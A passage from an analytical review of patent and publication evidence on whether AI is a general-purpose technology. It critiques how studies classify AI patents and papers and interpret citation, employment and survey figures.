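The test behind these figures is small, with 2,465 labelled examples, of which 492 are AI. Going by the published scores, the new classifiers found 449 of the 492 and wrongly labelled 14 other examples as AI. They found none of the six AI patents in one subfield, evolutionary computation, and Fang and colleagues dropped it from the rest of their study.

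The two classifiers also do not seem to have been tested on the same mix of patents. The office's classifier reportedly sorted 87.2 percent of patents correctly. That figure is consistent with its precision and recall only if about 11 percent of its test patents were AI, compared with 20 percent in the test of the new classifiers. The same error rates produce higher precision when AI patents are more common. At a 20 percent share, the office's classifier would have had a precision of about 58 percent. That is still much worse than the other classifier's, but the gap is smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

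The same effect matters when a classifier is applied to the full patent record instead of the test set. The 14 false alarms came from 1,973 patents that were not AI, an error rate of about 0.7 percent. If 2 percent of all patents concern speech technology, a classifier with these error rates would correctly label about 1,825 of every 100,000 patents as speech technology and wrongly label about 695. Its precision would be 72 percent instead of 97. Fang and colleagues count a patent as AI if any one of seven classifiers accepts it, so the false alarms of all seven add up. An estimate from 14 errors is rough, but precision on the full record is probably well below 97 percent.

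Hand-picked examples may also be easier to classify than other patents. The office chose its AI examples from patents that several classification systems agreed were AI, and drew its non-AI examples from the remaining patents. A tractor with a weed-spotting camera belongs to neither group, but borderline patents like this one matter most for judging whether AI has spread.

The labels themselves may also be wrong. Fang and colleagues criticise the office's labelled data for significant measurement error, but they train and test their own model on the same labels. Their classifier can therefore at best reproduce the office's definition of AI, which is broad. Their example of an AI hardware patent describes a filter that cleans up a signal by combining consecutive samples, which many engineers would call ordinary electronics.

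Fang and colleagues also ran two checks that rely less on the labels. They treated the patents that both classifiers accept as a core set, then compared the patents that only the new classifier accepts with those that only the other accepts. The new classifier's patents have closer citation links to the core and, in most subfields, weaker links to patents that both reject. Their vocabulary is also closer to the core in every subfield except language processing. This is good evidence that the new classifier is better at finding patents that resemble mainstream AI. It is weaker evidence that the classifier finds AI in unfamiliar fields, because a real application of AI in farming would cite farm patents and use farm vocabulary, and so would look like a mistake on both checks.

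Fang and colleagues identify AI patents more precisely, yet they label 21.2 percent of American patents granted in 2023 as AI, a higher share than any of the four methods gave for 2019. Part of the difference may be growth, but their share was already about 15 percent in 2014. Nobody has yet repeated the generality and complementarity calculations on their set, so it is unclear whether AI would look more or less general-purpose with a more precise definition.

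### Counts that cannot be compared

Published totals for AI patents can differ by more than a factor of ten and all be correct. WIPO counted about 14,000 generative AI families published worldwide in 2023. For the same year, Fang and colleagues counted 48,197 AI patents granted in the United States and 183,302 in China, about 231,000 in total.

The gap exists mainly because generative AI is a small part of what Fang and colleagues call AI. Their largest subfield is planning and control, which includes methods for working out and carrying out a sequence of actions. The units also differ, since WIPO counts published patent families, while Fang and colleagues count grants in each country.

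These differences affect growth as well as totals. Patents granted in 2023 came from applications filed several years earlier, mostly before ChatGPT, so they would show little of the surge in filings that WIPO found. An analyst who plotted the two series together could easily mistake the change of definition for a change in the technology.

### One technology or a system of several

The four methods may disagree partly because AI is not a single thing. Hötte and colleagues take this possibility from Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, who in 2021 described AI as an ecosystem of technologies that do different jobs, such as supplying data, making predictions and running software on devices. The economists Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova go further and argue that AI is better understood as a large technical system than as a general-purpose technology. The term "large technical system"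 comes from the history of electricity networks, where generators, cables, companies and rules developed together and none was much use alone.

On this view, each method captures a different part of the system. Using scientific citations identifies patents in drug research, using keywords identifies patents in robotics, and using WIPO's rules identifies patents in software. Pooling these patents produces a high generality score for the same reason that climate technologies have one.

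Some evidence fits the view that AI is a single technology, machine learning, with many applications. Fang and colleagues found that 46 percent of American AI patents and 49 percent of Chinese ones belong to at least two subfields, so the subfields overlap a good deal. Searching for a handful of terms, most of them about machine learning, also finds most of the patents in the keyword set.

The objection that AI is a system of technologies is stronger against the measurements than against calling AI general-purpose. Electricity was a system too, and most economists still call it general-purpose. But if AI is a system, an average over all its parts may describe none of them. Petralia found great variety even within electrical and computing patents, with some kinds growing quickly while others stagnated, and suggested defining technologies such as AI by combining much finer patent classes.

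The definition also matters for public support, because the usual argument for a subsidy assumes one core technology that every industry can build on. If AI is instead a chain of parts that depend on one another, a subsidy may mostly benefit whoever controls the scarcest part, and Hötte and colleagues warn that support without competition policy could entrench the leading firms. Separate indicators for chips, learning methods, language software and robots would help distinguish these cases. If only the learning methods had citations from many distant fields, the case for a single general-purpose technology would be stronger, but it would apply to machine learning more than to AI as a whole.

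## Patent evidence on AI's spread into other industries

AI came out of computing, so the case for calling it general-purpose depends on how inventors in other fields use it. Companies in other industries may file their own AI patents, cite other companies' AI patents, or invent more in their usual field after working on AI. Several recent studies have looked for these signs and mostly found them. The reliability of their findings depends on which patents each study counts as AI and what it compares AI with.

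### Who files AI patents

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2024) searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for AI keywords and found 101,594 patent families from 2000 to 2016. The researchers traced these to 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants, and looked up each one's industry, age and size in Orbis, a commercial database. From 2000–2005 to 2011–2016, the number of AI families nearly quadrupled, while the same applicants' other filings grew by 15 percent.

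Applicants in computing, electronics and telecommunications filed about half of AI patent families in the early 2000s and about 35 percent by the mid-2010s. The share from service industries outside computing rose from about 12 percent to 36 percent in 2016. The table shows the industries that changed most. Its last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the shares by the total number of families.

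| Applicant's industry | Share, 2000–2005 | Share, 2011–2016 | Families, 2000–2005 | Families, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 35% | 25% | 5,800 | 15,600 |
| Machinery | 16% | 11% | 2,700 | 6,900 |
| Transport equipment | 13% | 7% | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| Research and professional services | 7% | 11% | 1,200 | 6,900 |
| Education | 3% | 8% | 500 | 5,000 |
| Trade | 3% | 6% | 500 | 3,800 |

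Much of this shift went to research organisations. "Education" here mostly means universities, and a university that patents a speech recogniser is helping to produce AI, as a computing firm would. Trade is the table's clearest example of an industry using AI, and Damioli and colleagues link its growth to online shopping. Vehicles and machinery, where one might expect a general-purpose technology to appear early, lost share, although their filings at least doubled. Patents are also classified by the applicant's industry rather than the invention's use, so a software company's patent on crop spraying counts as computing.

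AI patenting became less concentrated too. The 50 largest applicants filed about half of AI patent families in the early 2000s and less than 30 percent by the mid-2010s. In a typical year of the mid-2010s, almost 70 percent of applicants were filing their first AI patent, up from just over 55 percent a decade earlier. The average age of these newcomers fell from 19 years to 12 over the same period.

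In 2016, applicants founded since 2000 filed 55 percent of the AI families but only 25 percent of the sample's other families. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that AI attracted young organisations in particular, because the sample leaves out every young firm that patented only in other fields. The database also covers American applicants poorly, though it includes IBM, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia.

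### A new technology or more computing

Damioli and colleagues asked whether AI is starting a new "technological paradigm", a set of core technologies, methods and practices that dominates a period, as electricity and mass production once did. The rival view is that AI continues the computing era, in which faster chips, plentiful data and better algorithms let software do more, but companies and engineers went on building in much the same way.

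The evidence is mixed on whether AI is an extension of computing or a separate technology. Igna and Venturini, cited by Damioli and colleagues, found that among innovative European companies between 1995 and 2016, those with earlier computing patents were more likely to patent in AI. They also found that the factors behind invention in the two fields were becoming less similar. AI may also suit different uses because it makes predictions, whereas computers calculate and the internet manages information.

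Damioli and colleagues read new entrants, falling concentration and a move into other industries as signs of a new paradigm because all three accompanied earlier ones. Repeating the calculations on computing fields outside AI, such as databases or wireless networks, would test this reading. If universities and young firms also took a growing share of those patents, the pattern would not be specific to AI. The study instead compares AI patents with all the applicants' other patents, which include engines and chemicals.

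The journal version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), ends more cautiously than the working paper. It says AI may be "a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm" (ICT is information and communication technology). AI would then be the latest stage of a technology that already counts as general-purpose, and it would need better scores than the rest of computing to count as a separate one. Hötte and colleagues did find that AI patents reach more fields than computing patents do, at least up to 2019.

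### Whether AI patents lead to further inventions

Damioli and colleagues examined whether AI prompts further invention by looking at 10,624 applicants whose first AI patent came between 2003 and 2013. The average applicant filed 24.4 non-AI patent families in the three years before that patent and 43.6 in the three years after, an increase of 79 percent. Over the same decade, non-AI filings in the full sample grew by an average of 5.9 percent every three years.

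As they acknowledge, the data do not allow a proper control group. An organisation that expands its research will file more patents of every kind, including AI patents, and that increase alone can produce this pattern. Suppose each of a company's patents has a 1 percent chance of mentioning AI, whatever the company's plans are. In a year when it files 10 patents, it has about a 10 percent chance of filing at least one AI patent. In a year when it files 100, the chance is about 63 percent. Its first AI patent will therefore tend to arrive just as its filings rise sharply, even if AI contributes nothing to the others.

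The gains were also very uneven. The tenth of applicants with the most earlier patents accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, while the bottom three-quarters, who had almost no earlier patents, added about half a patent each. Damioli and colleagues conclude that a firm needs an established research base before AI can help it much, but growth among a few large patent owners would produce the same pattern.

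*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, a comparison missing from the evidence above. It dates adoption from the installation of AI products. The adopters went on to patent more, and their later patents received more citations and had higher generality. Large firms did not account for most of the effect. This is better evidence, though it concerns firms that buy AI, not firms that invent it. Adopters also choose when to adopt, and a firm may install AI because it is about to expand its research.

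### AI and non-AI patents from one company

Companies differ in how much they patent, how widely others cite their patents and how they write applications. Lee and Jung (2026), in *Technological impact, generality, and complementarity of artificial intelligence patents*, avoided these differences by studying only Samsung Electronics. They collected 86,824 US patents that the company applied for between 1982 and 2018. The US patent office's classifier labels 6,915 of them as AI. Lee and Jung matched AI patents with non-AI patents that shared at least one technical class and had similar filing dates, numbers of inventors and numbers of claims, which left 4,936 AI patents and 5,759 others.

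The AI patents received about 17.6 percent more citations in their first five years than their matched counterparts, or 21 percent more if Samsung's citations to its own patents are left out. But when Lee and Jung no longer required matched patents to share a class, the gap shrank to about 10 percent and was not statistically significant. They attributed this to the greater mix of technologies in the larger sample. The stricter matching had removed 29 percent of Samsung's AI patents for lack of a close counterpart, so the 17.6 percent figure applies to the AI patents that most resemble Samsung's other work.

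AI patents still scored higher on generality with the looser matching, but the difference is small. Among patents with at least two citations, AI patents scored 0.02 higher on the scale from 0 to 1 after adjustment for the number of citations.

Their measure of complementarity improves on counting classes, because it asks how often two classes would meet by chance. Suppose a company has 10,000 patents, of which 500 are in image recognition and 200 in camera lenses. If the classes were independent, 500 × 200 / 10,000 = 10 patents would be in both. If 25 are, the pair is more common than chance would produce. To express the difference in standard units, Lee and Jung use

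λ = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the observed number, μ the expected number and σ the standard deviation under random assignment. Here σ is about 3, so λ is about 5. They rescale λ to run from 0 to 1 and average it over all the pairs of classes on a patent.

AI patents scored 0.005 higher than their matches, a statistically significant but tiny difference given that the average score was 0.10. A high score also means that a patent combines classes that often go together. A patent that combined lenses with crop spraying for the first time would therefore score low, even though economists hope to see such combinations from a general-purpose technology.

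Labelling errors probably make the citation gap look smaller than it is. Fang and colleagues estimated that only about 40 percent of the patents the classifier labels as AI really are AI. If that holds here, and the mislabelled patents attract ordinary numbers of citations, the gap for real AI patents would be above 40 percent. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only Samsung. From 2010 to 2018, 38 percent of the company's AI patents concerned computer vision, as might be expected of a maker of phones and televisions. The study is good evidence that AI was a fertile part of consumer electronics, but it offers little evidence about farming or chemicals.

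### Generative AI patents

*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), an OECD paper, considers generative AI alone and concludes that it appears to have all three defining characteristics of a general-purpose technology and "considerable potential to qualify" as one. PPC Land's trade-press summary, *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, gives the main patent figures. Between 2000 and 2023, software accounted for 32,780 generative AI applications, life and medical sciences for 5,994, business solutions for 5,473, and banking and finance for 1,420. More than 80 percent of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and those published in 2018 received citations from 34 technology fields.

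Both citation figures need a benchmark. In Lee and Jung's Samsung data, only 47 percent of patents had any citation after five years, so 80 percent after three years looks high. But the 47 and 80 percent figures may come from different patent offices, and counting citations to a whole patent family finds more than counting citations to a single document.

The count of 34 fields is weaker evidence of spread than it seems. WIPO's widely used list of technology fields has 35 entries, so if the OECD used that list, generative AI had reached nearly all of them. But a large set of patents can easily reach nearly every field, because even a field that supplies only 0.5 percent of the citations has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 of them.

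The most original part of the analysis traces citation chains that start and end with generative AI patents. For example, a hospital-software patent might cite a generative AI patent and then be cited by a later one. Such a chain is a sign of the feedback loop behind general-purpose technologies, which most patent indicators don't measure. PPC Land reports that the number of generative AI patents at the end of such chains rose between 2010 and 2022. But both kinds of patent were growing in number, so chains would have become more common even if inventors had chosen their citations at random.

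### Inventions that cite AI

An inventor in another industry can use AI without filing an AI patent. Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, looked for such inventions among the 8.4 million patents that the US patent office granted between 1979 and 2024. Of the 6.7 million outside information technology (IT), they found 300,865 that cite at least one AI patent. The share has risen steadily, to about 10 percent of non-IT patents since 2022.

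One example is a 2021 patent on a device for microsurgery. A camera records the surgeon's work area, and software picks out the part that matters and magnifies it as conditions change. The patent builds on two patents from 2012 and 2014 on biometrics and facial recognition. The device therefore depends on methods that others developed to recognise faces, although few people would look for a surgical tool in a list of AI patents.

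American companies were well ahead in this kind of invention. For all patents outside IT, the gap between the American and European shares of the office's grants fell from about 40 percentage points in the late 1990s to about 20 at the end of the period. For AI-citing patents, the gap grew from about 40 points to about 50. European firms may cite European documents more often, but the American lead remained when Morse and Nain included foreign citations.

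They then tested whether investors value AI-citing patents more, estimating each patent's value from how its owner's share price moved when the patent was granted. Outside IT, an AI-citing patent was worth about 0.4 percent more than other patents in the same technical class and year, after allowing for differences between firms. The premium fell to about 0.2 percent and was only marginally significant when they compared patents that the same firm received in the same year. Inside IT, citing AI made no difference to a patent's value.

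The employment effect is larger. Morse and Nain estimate that a company of 10,000 people that raises the AI-citing share of its patents by 13 percentage points would have about 120 more employees after five years than it would have had otherwise. Sales, profits and capital grew as well. Most of the gain came from patents unrelated to automation, although 35 percent of the AI-citing patents were related to it. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose slightly in the simplest calculation, but the increase disappeared in the more demanding ones. The firms apparently grew by selling more rather than by producing more efficiently.

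Ambitious firms may both cite AI and hire, so Morse and Nain looked for a reason to cite AI outside the firm's control. They used the number of AI patents from universities and federal laboratories near where the firm's inventors live. They argue that a nearby laboratory makes it easier to learn about AI but should not otherwise affect one firm's hiring. With this method, the estimated effect on employment was two to eight times as large. The first estimate may have been too low, or firms with inventors near leading laboratories may differ in other ways that help them grow.

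The March 2026 draft also reports identical figures for employment and capital in the full-sample version of this test, including the number of observations, which is almost certainly a copying error. The other designs also showed employment gains, so the finding does not depend on that table.

### Which classes count as AI

All these results depend on which cited patents are AI. Morse and Nain use six groups from the International Patent Classification:

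| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| G06N3 | computing based on biological models, including neural networks |
| G06N5 | computing that uses knowledge-based models |
| G06N7 | computing based on specific mathematical models |
| G06N10 | quantum computing |
| G06F15 | digital computers in general, and data-processing equipment |
| G06K9 | recognising patterns |

The list omits G06N20, the official classification's separate group for machine learning. It will still capture many patents on neural networks through G06N3, but a patent on another learning method, such as decision trees, may be only in G06N20. Since machine learning has dominated recent AI, the omission removes AI patents mostly from the end of the period and makes recent growth look too slow.

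Two groups on the list, quantum computing and digital computers in general, have little to do with AI. Quantum computing is young and has few patents to cite, so it probably matters little. Digital computers are a much bigger problem. A 1990 patent on an engine controller that cited a patent on computer design would count as having absorbed AI. This inflates the totals in every period, and probably most in the early decades, when computers were spreading through industry and AI patents were rare.

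Together, these errors could make the measured trend understate or overstate AI's spread. Suppose that 7 percent of patents outside IT cited the six groups in 2000 and 10 percent did in 2023, and that no patent cited both AI and general computing. The share citing general computing may have stayed at 6 percent while the share citing AI rose from 1 percent to 7 percent, with the list missing 3 points of the 2023 AI share. Alternatively, the share citing AI may have stayed at 1 percent while the share citing general computing rose from 6 percent to 9 percent. AI use would have risen sevenfold in the first case and stayed flat in the second, but the measured trend would be the same.

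In 2022 the patent classification moved most image recognition from G06K9 to a new subclass, G06V, which is on neither the list of AI groups nor the list of IT classes that Morse and Nain exclude. If they used the classes assigned at grant, a new patent labeled only G06V would count as an invention outside IT. It would probably cite older image-recognition patents in G06K9 and so also count as AI-citing. Some of the 10 percent since 2022 may therefore be AI inventions that cite AI.

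The surgical device would count as AI under any sensible list, since it builds on facial recognition. The employment and value estimates depend more on the choice of list, because they pool patents back to 1979 and may partly reflect the benefits of computers. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* reports a very different trend, in which AI rose from 7 percent of all innovations in industries outside IT in 2001 to 23 percent in 2023. One would expect fewer firms to invent AI than to cite it, but the figures are 23 percent for inventing and 10 percent for citing, which suggests that the two studies define AI differently.

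The calculations could easily be repeated with general computers and quantum computing removed, and with machine learning and the new image-recognition classes added. If the rise in AI-citing patents, the American lead and the employment effect all still appeared, the case would be much stronger.

### What random citation would produce

Even a perfect list of AI classes would leave two problems. One is that these studies mostly cover AI before large language models. Damioli and colleagues' data end in 2016, and the Samsung patents date from 2018 or earlier. Morse and Nain include patents granted in 2024, but inventors probably applied for most of those before ChatGPT. Scherer (2026), *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach*, reports that in WIPO's latest figures generative AI filings have spread beyond software companies to industries from utilities to manufacturing,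 but those patents are too new to have collected many citations.

The other problem is that there are many more AI patents to cite than there used to be. If an inventor picked earlier patents blindly, the chance of hitting at least one AI patent would be

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

where a is AI's share of the patents available and n is the number of citations the inventor makes. In Morse and Nain's data on public companies, about 5.4 percent of all patents are AI by their list, and a typical patent outside IT cites seven earlier patents. Blind choice would make about 32 percent of the patents outside IT AI-citing. The actual figure is 6.7 percent. Inventors mostly cite their own field, so blind choice is a poor guide to the level.

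The share of patents outside IT that cite AI can rise even if inventors become no more inclined to use it. Suppose these inventors always cite AI patents at one-fifth of the rate expected if they chose patents at random. If AI grows from 2 percent of the available patents to 6 percent, the chance that any one citation goes to AI rises from 0.4 to 1.2 percent. With seven citations per patent, the share of patents citing AI rises from 2.8 to 8.1 percent. A rise in citations per patent would push the share up further, as with the combustion engine in Graham and Iacopetta.

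If there are three times as many AI patents and each is cited as often by patents in other fields as before, AI's total influence has grown. But that growth would not be evidence that AI is becoming easier to apply elsewhere, which is how people tend to interpret a rising share of patents that cite AI.

A researcher could separate the two effects by simulation. Each run would keep every citing patent, its number of citations and the year of each patent it cites, but replace each cited patent with one drawn at random from the same year. The researcher would count the AI-citing patents in each of many runs, much as Lee and Jung compare class pairs with random assignment, and then track the ratio of actual to expected citations to AI from year to year.

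Suppose that farm-machinery patents make 10,000 citations in one period, and 90 go to AI patents. If AI makes up 3 percent of the available patents, random citation would produce 300, so the ratio of actual to expected citations is 0.3. In a later period, 240 of 10,000 citations go to AI, which now makes up 6 percent of available patents. Random citation would produce 600, so the ratio is 0.4. Citations to AI are now 2.7 times as high. AI's larger share of patents accounts for a doubling, and the further increase of one third reflects a greater inclination to cite AI.

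The ratio has to be calculated separately for each citing field. If medical device patents cite AI more than textile patents do, and medical devices become a larger share of all patents, the overall ratio will rise even if the ratio within each field stays the same. Running the same simulation on another fast-growing part of computing, such as wireless communication, would also help. If other industries' ratio for wireless patents rose as quickly as their ratio for AI patents, the most likely explanation would be that their products were becoming more digital in general, as the continuation view implies.

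## Evidence from scientific papers that use or cite AI

Some of AI's spread appears in scientific papers but not in patents. For example, a biologist who trains a neural network to classify cells will probably publish the method but may never patent anything. Researchers count the papers that use AI in each field, measure how widely other papers cite them, and trace citations from patents to papers.

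### Deep learning as a method of invention

The economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern compiled the 2018 keyword list that Hötte and colleagues used. The three economists asked whether deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was an invention in the method of invention, meaning a tool that changes how people make discoveries. One of their examples is optical lenses, which not only helped people to see through spectacles but also changed what scientists could study, through telescopes and microscopes.

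Such a tool need not be a general-purpose technology. Software for analysing brain scans transformed brain research but has little use outside it. Conversely, the economists thought that robots such as self-driving cars might become general-purpose without changing how people do research. They suggested that deep learning could be general-purpose and also change how people do research, in which case it would speed up invention in many industries at once. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, conclude from emerging evidence that generative AI belongs in both categories.

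Cockburn's team sorted about 96,000 AI papers published up to 2015 into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow logical rules) and learning. By 2015 nearly two-thirds of new AI papers were outside computer science. Papers that applied learning methods in other fields more than doubled in seven years, to just under half of all AI papers, with large gains in medicine, radiology and economics. The team thought it was far too early to look for knowledge flowing back from these fields to AI.

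Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, tested all three criteria for a general-purpose technology on about 130,000 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They used an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, rather than keywords chosen in advance, and two of these groups concerned deep learning. Papers matching either group rose from 3 percent of the total before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards. The share rose in virtually every subject, and in most subjects deep learning papers were over-represented among the most-cited quarter of papers.

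All of these papers were in computer science or machine learning, however, so the study's "fields" are subjects such as computer vision and cryptography. The results are good evidence that deep learning spread through computing, but not that it reached other fields such as chemistry. The choice of method also affected the results, as it did with patents. Cockburn's team classified computer vision separately from deep learning, while Klinger and colleagues found that vision was one of its main applications.

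### Counting AI papers in every field

Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, searched the abstracts of about 77 million papers in 20 fields, from agriculture to philosophy, for AI terms. They found that engagement with AI grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, when nearly 9 percent of papers contained such a term.

A few new AI journals could have produced that growth by themselves. Duede and colleagues therefore measured how evenly AI papers were spread across each field's journals and conferences. They calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and subtracted it from one to get a score they call ubiquity. In a field with four journals, ubiquity is 0.25 if only one of them publishes any AI papers. If AI papers make up 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent of the four journals' output, ubiquity is 0.75.

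Ubiquity rose in all 20 fields, but part of the rise follows automatically from growth in the number of AI papers, because a handful of papers cannot reach many journals. If AI papers were placed at random in a field with 100 journals that publish 100 papers each, ubiquity would be about 0.09 with 10 AI papers and about 0.48 with 100. A fairer test would compare each year's score with the score that random placement would give.

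Duede and colleagues also compared the content of AI papers with that of other papers in the same field, using a language model that places texts on similar subjects close together. As AI work spread, the two groups became less alike in 16 of the 20 fields. Most of the changes were small, and the largest was a 12.7 percent fall in similarity, in environmental science.

Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) found in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* that researchers who mainly develop AI rarely collaborate with those who apply it. Some separation is normal, since most engineers who redesigned factories around electric motors did not design the motors. But joint work is one way developers learn what users need, and without it the feedback between developers and users weakens.

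### More citations, narrower topics

The largest study of AI's effects on scientists appeared in *Nature* in 2026. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI itself. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI papers from titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total. AI's share of papers grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025.

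Scientists who published AI papers produced about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others.

The study counts scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper, which probably explains part of the gap in output. People who publish more have more chances to publish an AI paper, just as companies that file more patents are more likely to have one that mentions AI. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Comparing papers instead of scientists avoids the bias from how the study identifies users, and AI papers received about twice as many citations a year as other papers.

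The same study found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues sampled both kinds from each discipline, represented each paper as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the diameter of each sample. The diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI samples. The main reason appears to be that AI needs data, so researchers who use it choose questions with plenty of data.

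This compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI, so it does not show that scientists as a whole now study fewer subjects. Any set of papers chosen because they share a method may also look somewhat narrow, since they use the same vocabulary. Repeating the calculation for papers that use mass spectrometry, for instance, would show how much of the 4.63 percent is specific to AI.

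Citations among follow-on papers are more direct evidence of whether AI prompts further invention. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. When a new line of research takes off, later papers usually build on each other. Here, many authors built on the same well-known AI paper but paid less attention to each other's work.

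### Why AI papers in neuroscience travel less far

Hao and colleagues also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a range of topics about 3 percent wider than a non-AI paper and its citations. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, found the opposite within neuroscience. The study covers 855,691 papers from 1970 to 2020, of which 26,374 contain AI terms in the title or abstract.

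Fontaine placed the papers on a two-dimensional map according to their wording and calculated how far each paper's citations spread:

r = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

Here N is the number of citing papers and each d is the distance on the map from the cited paper to one of them. If four papers cite an article, three at a distance of 1 and one at a distance of 5, then r is √(28/4), or about 2.6. Dividing r by the distance to the farthest paper on the map gives a score between 0 and 1, which makes papers at the edge of the map comparable with those in the middle.

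Since the 1990s, AI papers have mostly scored below other neuroscience papers of the same year. Their citations came largely from their own subfields, and AI concepts moved away from the centre of almost every subfield's network of ideas. An earlier study, *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023), offers a social explanation, finding that AI specialists in neuroscience formed a separate community and published in a small set of journals. Fontaine adds a technical explanation, that a model trained to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease cannot predict the course of Parkinson's.

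The two results need not conflict. Hao and colleagues averaged over six disciplines. A study that explains an image-recognition method may interest physicists as well as doctors, even if most neuroscience models are used only in the field where they were built. AI could be general-purpose as a method while its typical application remains narrow, much as a pooled generality index can be high when the average patent's is low. Fontaine's map is also rough, since a paper kept on average only 10.8 percent of its 100 nearest neighbours after the reduction to two dimensions. The data stop before large language models, which can be applied across subjects far more easily than a network trained on brain scans.

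### Publishing with a method and relying on it

A keyword count doesn't distinguish papers that use AI from papers that only discuss it, and Duede and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell the two apart. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so for foundation models, large models that are expensive to train but that other people can reuse for many tasks.

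Researchers collected 522,248 papers that cite any of 1,629 foundation models. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the sentences around it, as a background mention, use of a model as it stands, or use of a model after further training, and then corrected for the language model's mistakes. The share of all papers that used a foundation model, with or without further training, rose from 0.06 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2024. A further 2.5 percent of papers in 2024 mentioned one only as background. Over the previous five years, counting citations would have overstated use by 160 percent, or 260 papers counted for every 100 that used a model.

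| Study | What counts as an AI paper | Papers covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duede and colleagues | the abstract contains an AI term | 20 fields, 2022 | nearly 9% |
| Hao and colleagues | a classifier labels the title and abstract as AI | six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | 0.75% |
| Trišović and colleagues | the authors use a foundation model that they cite | 23 fields, 2024 | 1.5% |

Use of foundation models varies widely by field. In 2024, 38 percent of linguistics papers used one, compared with 19 percent in computer science and 4.3 percent in engineering. The share had reached 1 percent in 17 of the 23 fields, which is wide use by the usual test, though the level is low in most fields. For comparison, Trišović and colleagues cite an estimate that 36 percent of biomedical studies use microscopes.

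Background mentions of AI are the biggest problem in fields that study AI's effects. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, describes research finding that the number of papers on generative AI grew especially fast in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where AI's effects on society have become a major subject. A paper on whether pupils cheat with chatbots would match a keyword search even if the research used only interviews.

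Scientists can also depend on AI without their papers showing it. One might use a language model to find the literature, write the analysis code and draft the text, then describe only the experiment. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers adopting AI had more novel content and more citations, but notes that publication records do not allow systematic measurement of AI use for writing and productivity. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counts a language model only when it is part of the method that produced a result, which excludes help with writing. That rule is sensible for finding AI that shapes results, but the count could be low even if nearly every author used a chatbot.

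### What scientists report

Surveys can reveal these hidden uses. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half said they used some form of AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

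AI did not speed up every stage of research. According to Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. If AI generates ideas faster than laboratories can test them, the number of discoveries will rise by less than the hours saved would imply.

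The level of use is less certain. Only 7.2 percent of the 637 said they used AI rarely or never, but they were recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Other surveys find many more non-users. BizPac Review (2026) reports that in a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, 25 percent used AI for research daily and 34 percent never did. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, a survey of 6,215 researchers at two organisations, found that 25.9 percent used it at least daily and 22.2 percent never did. Polls about AI may attract people who feel strongly about it in either direction. The two-organisation survey is probably the most reliable because its respondents broadly represent their employers' researchers, but its results apply only to those two employers.

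Even these lower figures are far above the share of papers that use a foundation model. Some of the difference comes from timing, because the count of papers stops in 2024. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a global survey in which the share of researchers using AI tools rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2025. Much of the rest arises because scientists often use AI for reading and writing, which methods sections don't normally mention. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that these two activities made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

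### When a keyword stops separating papers

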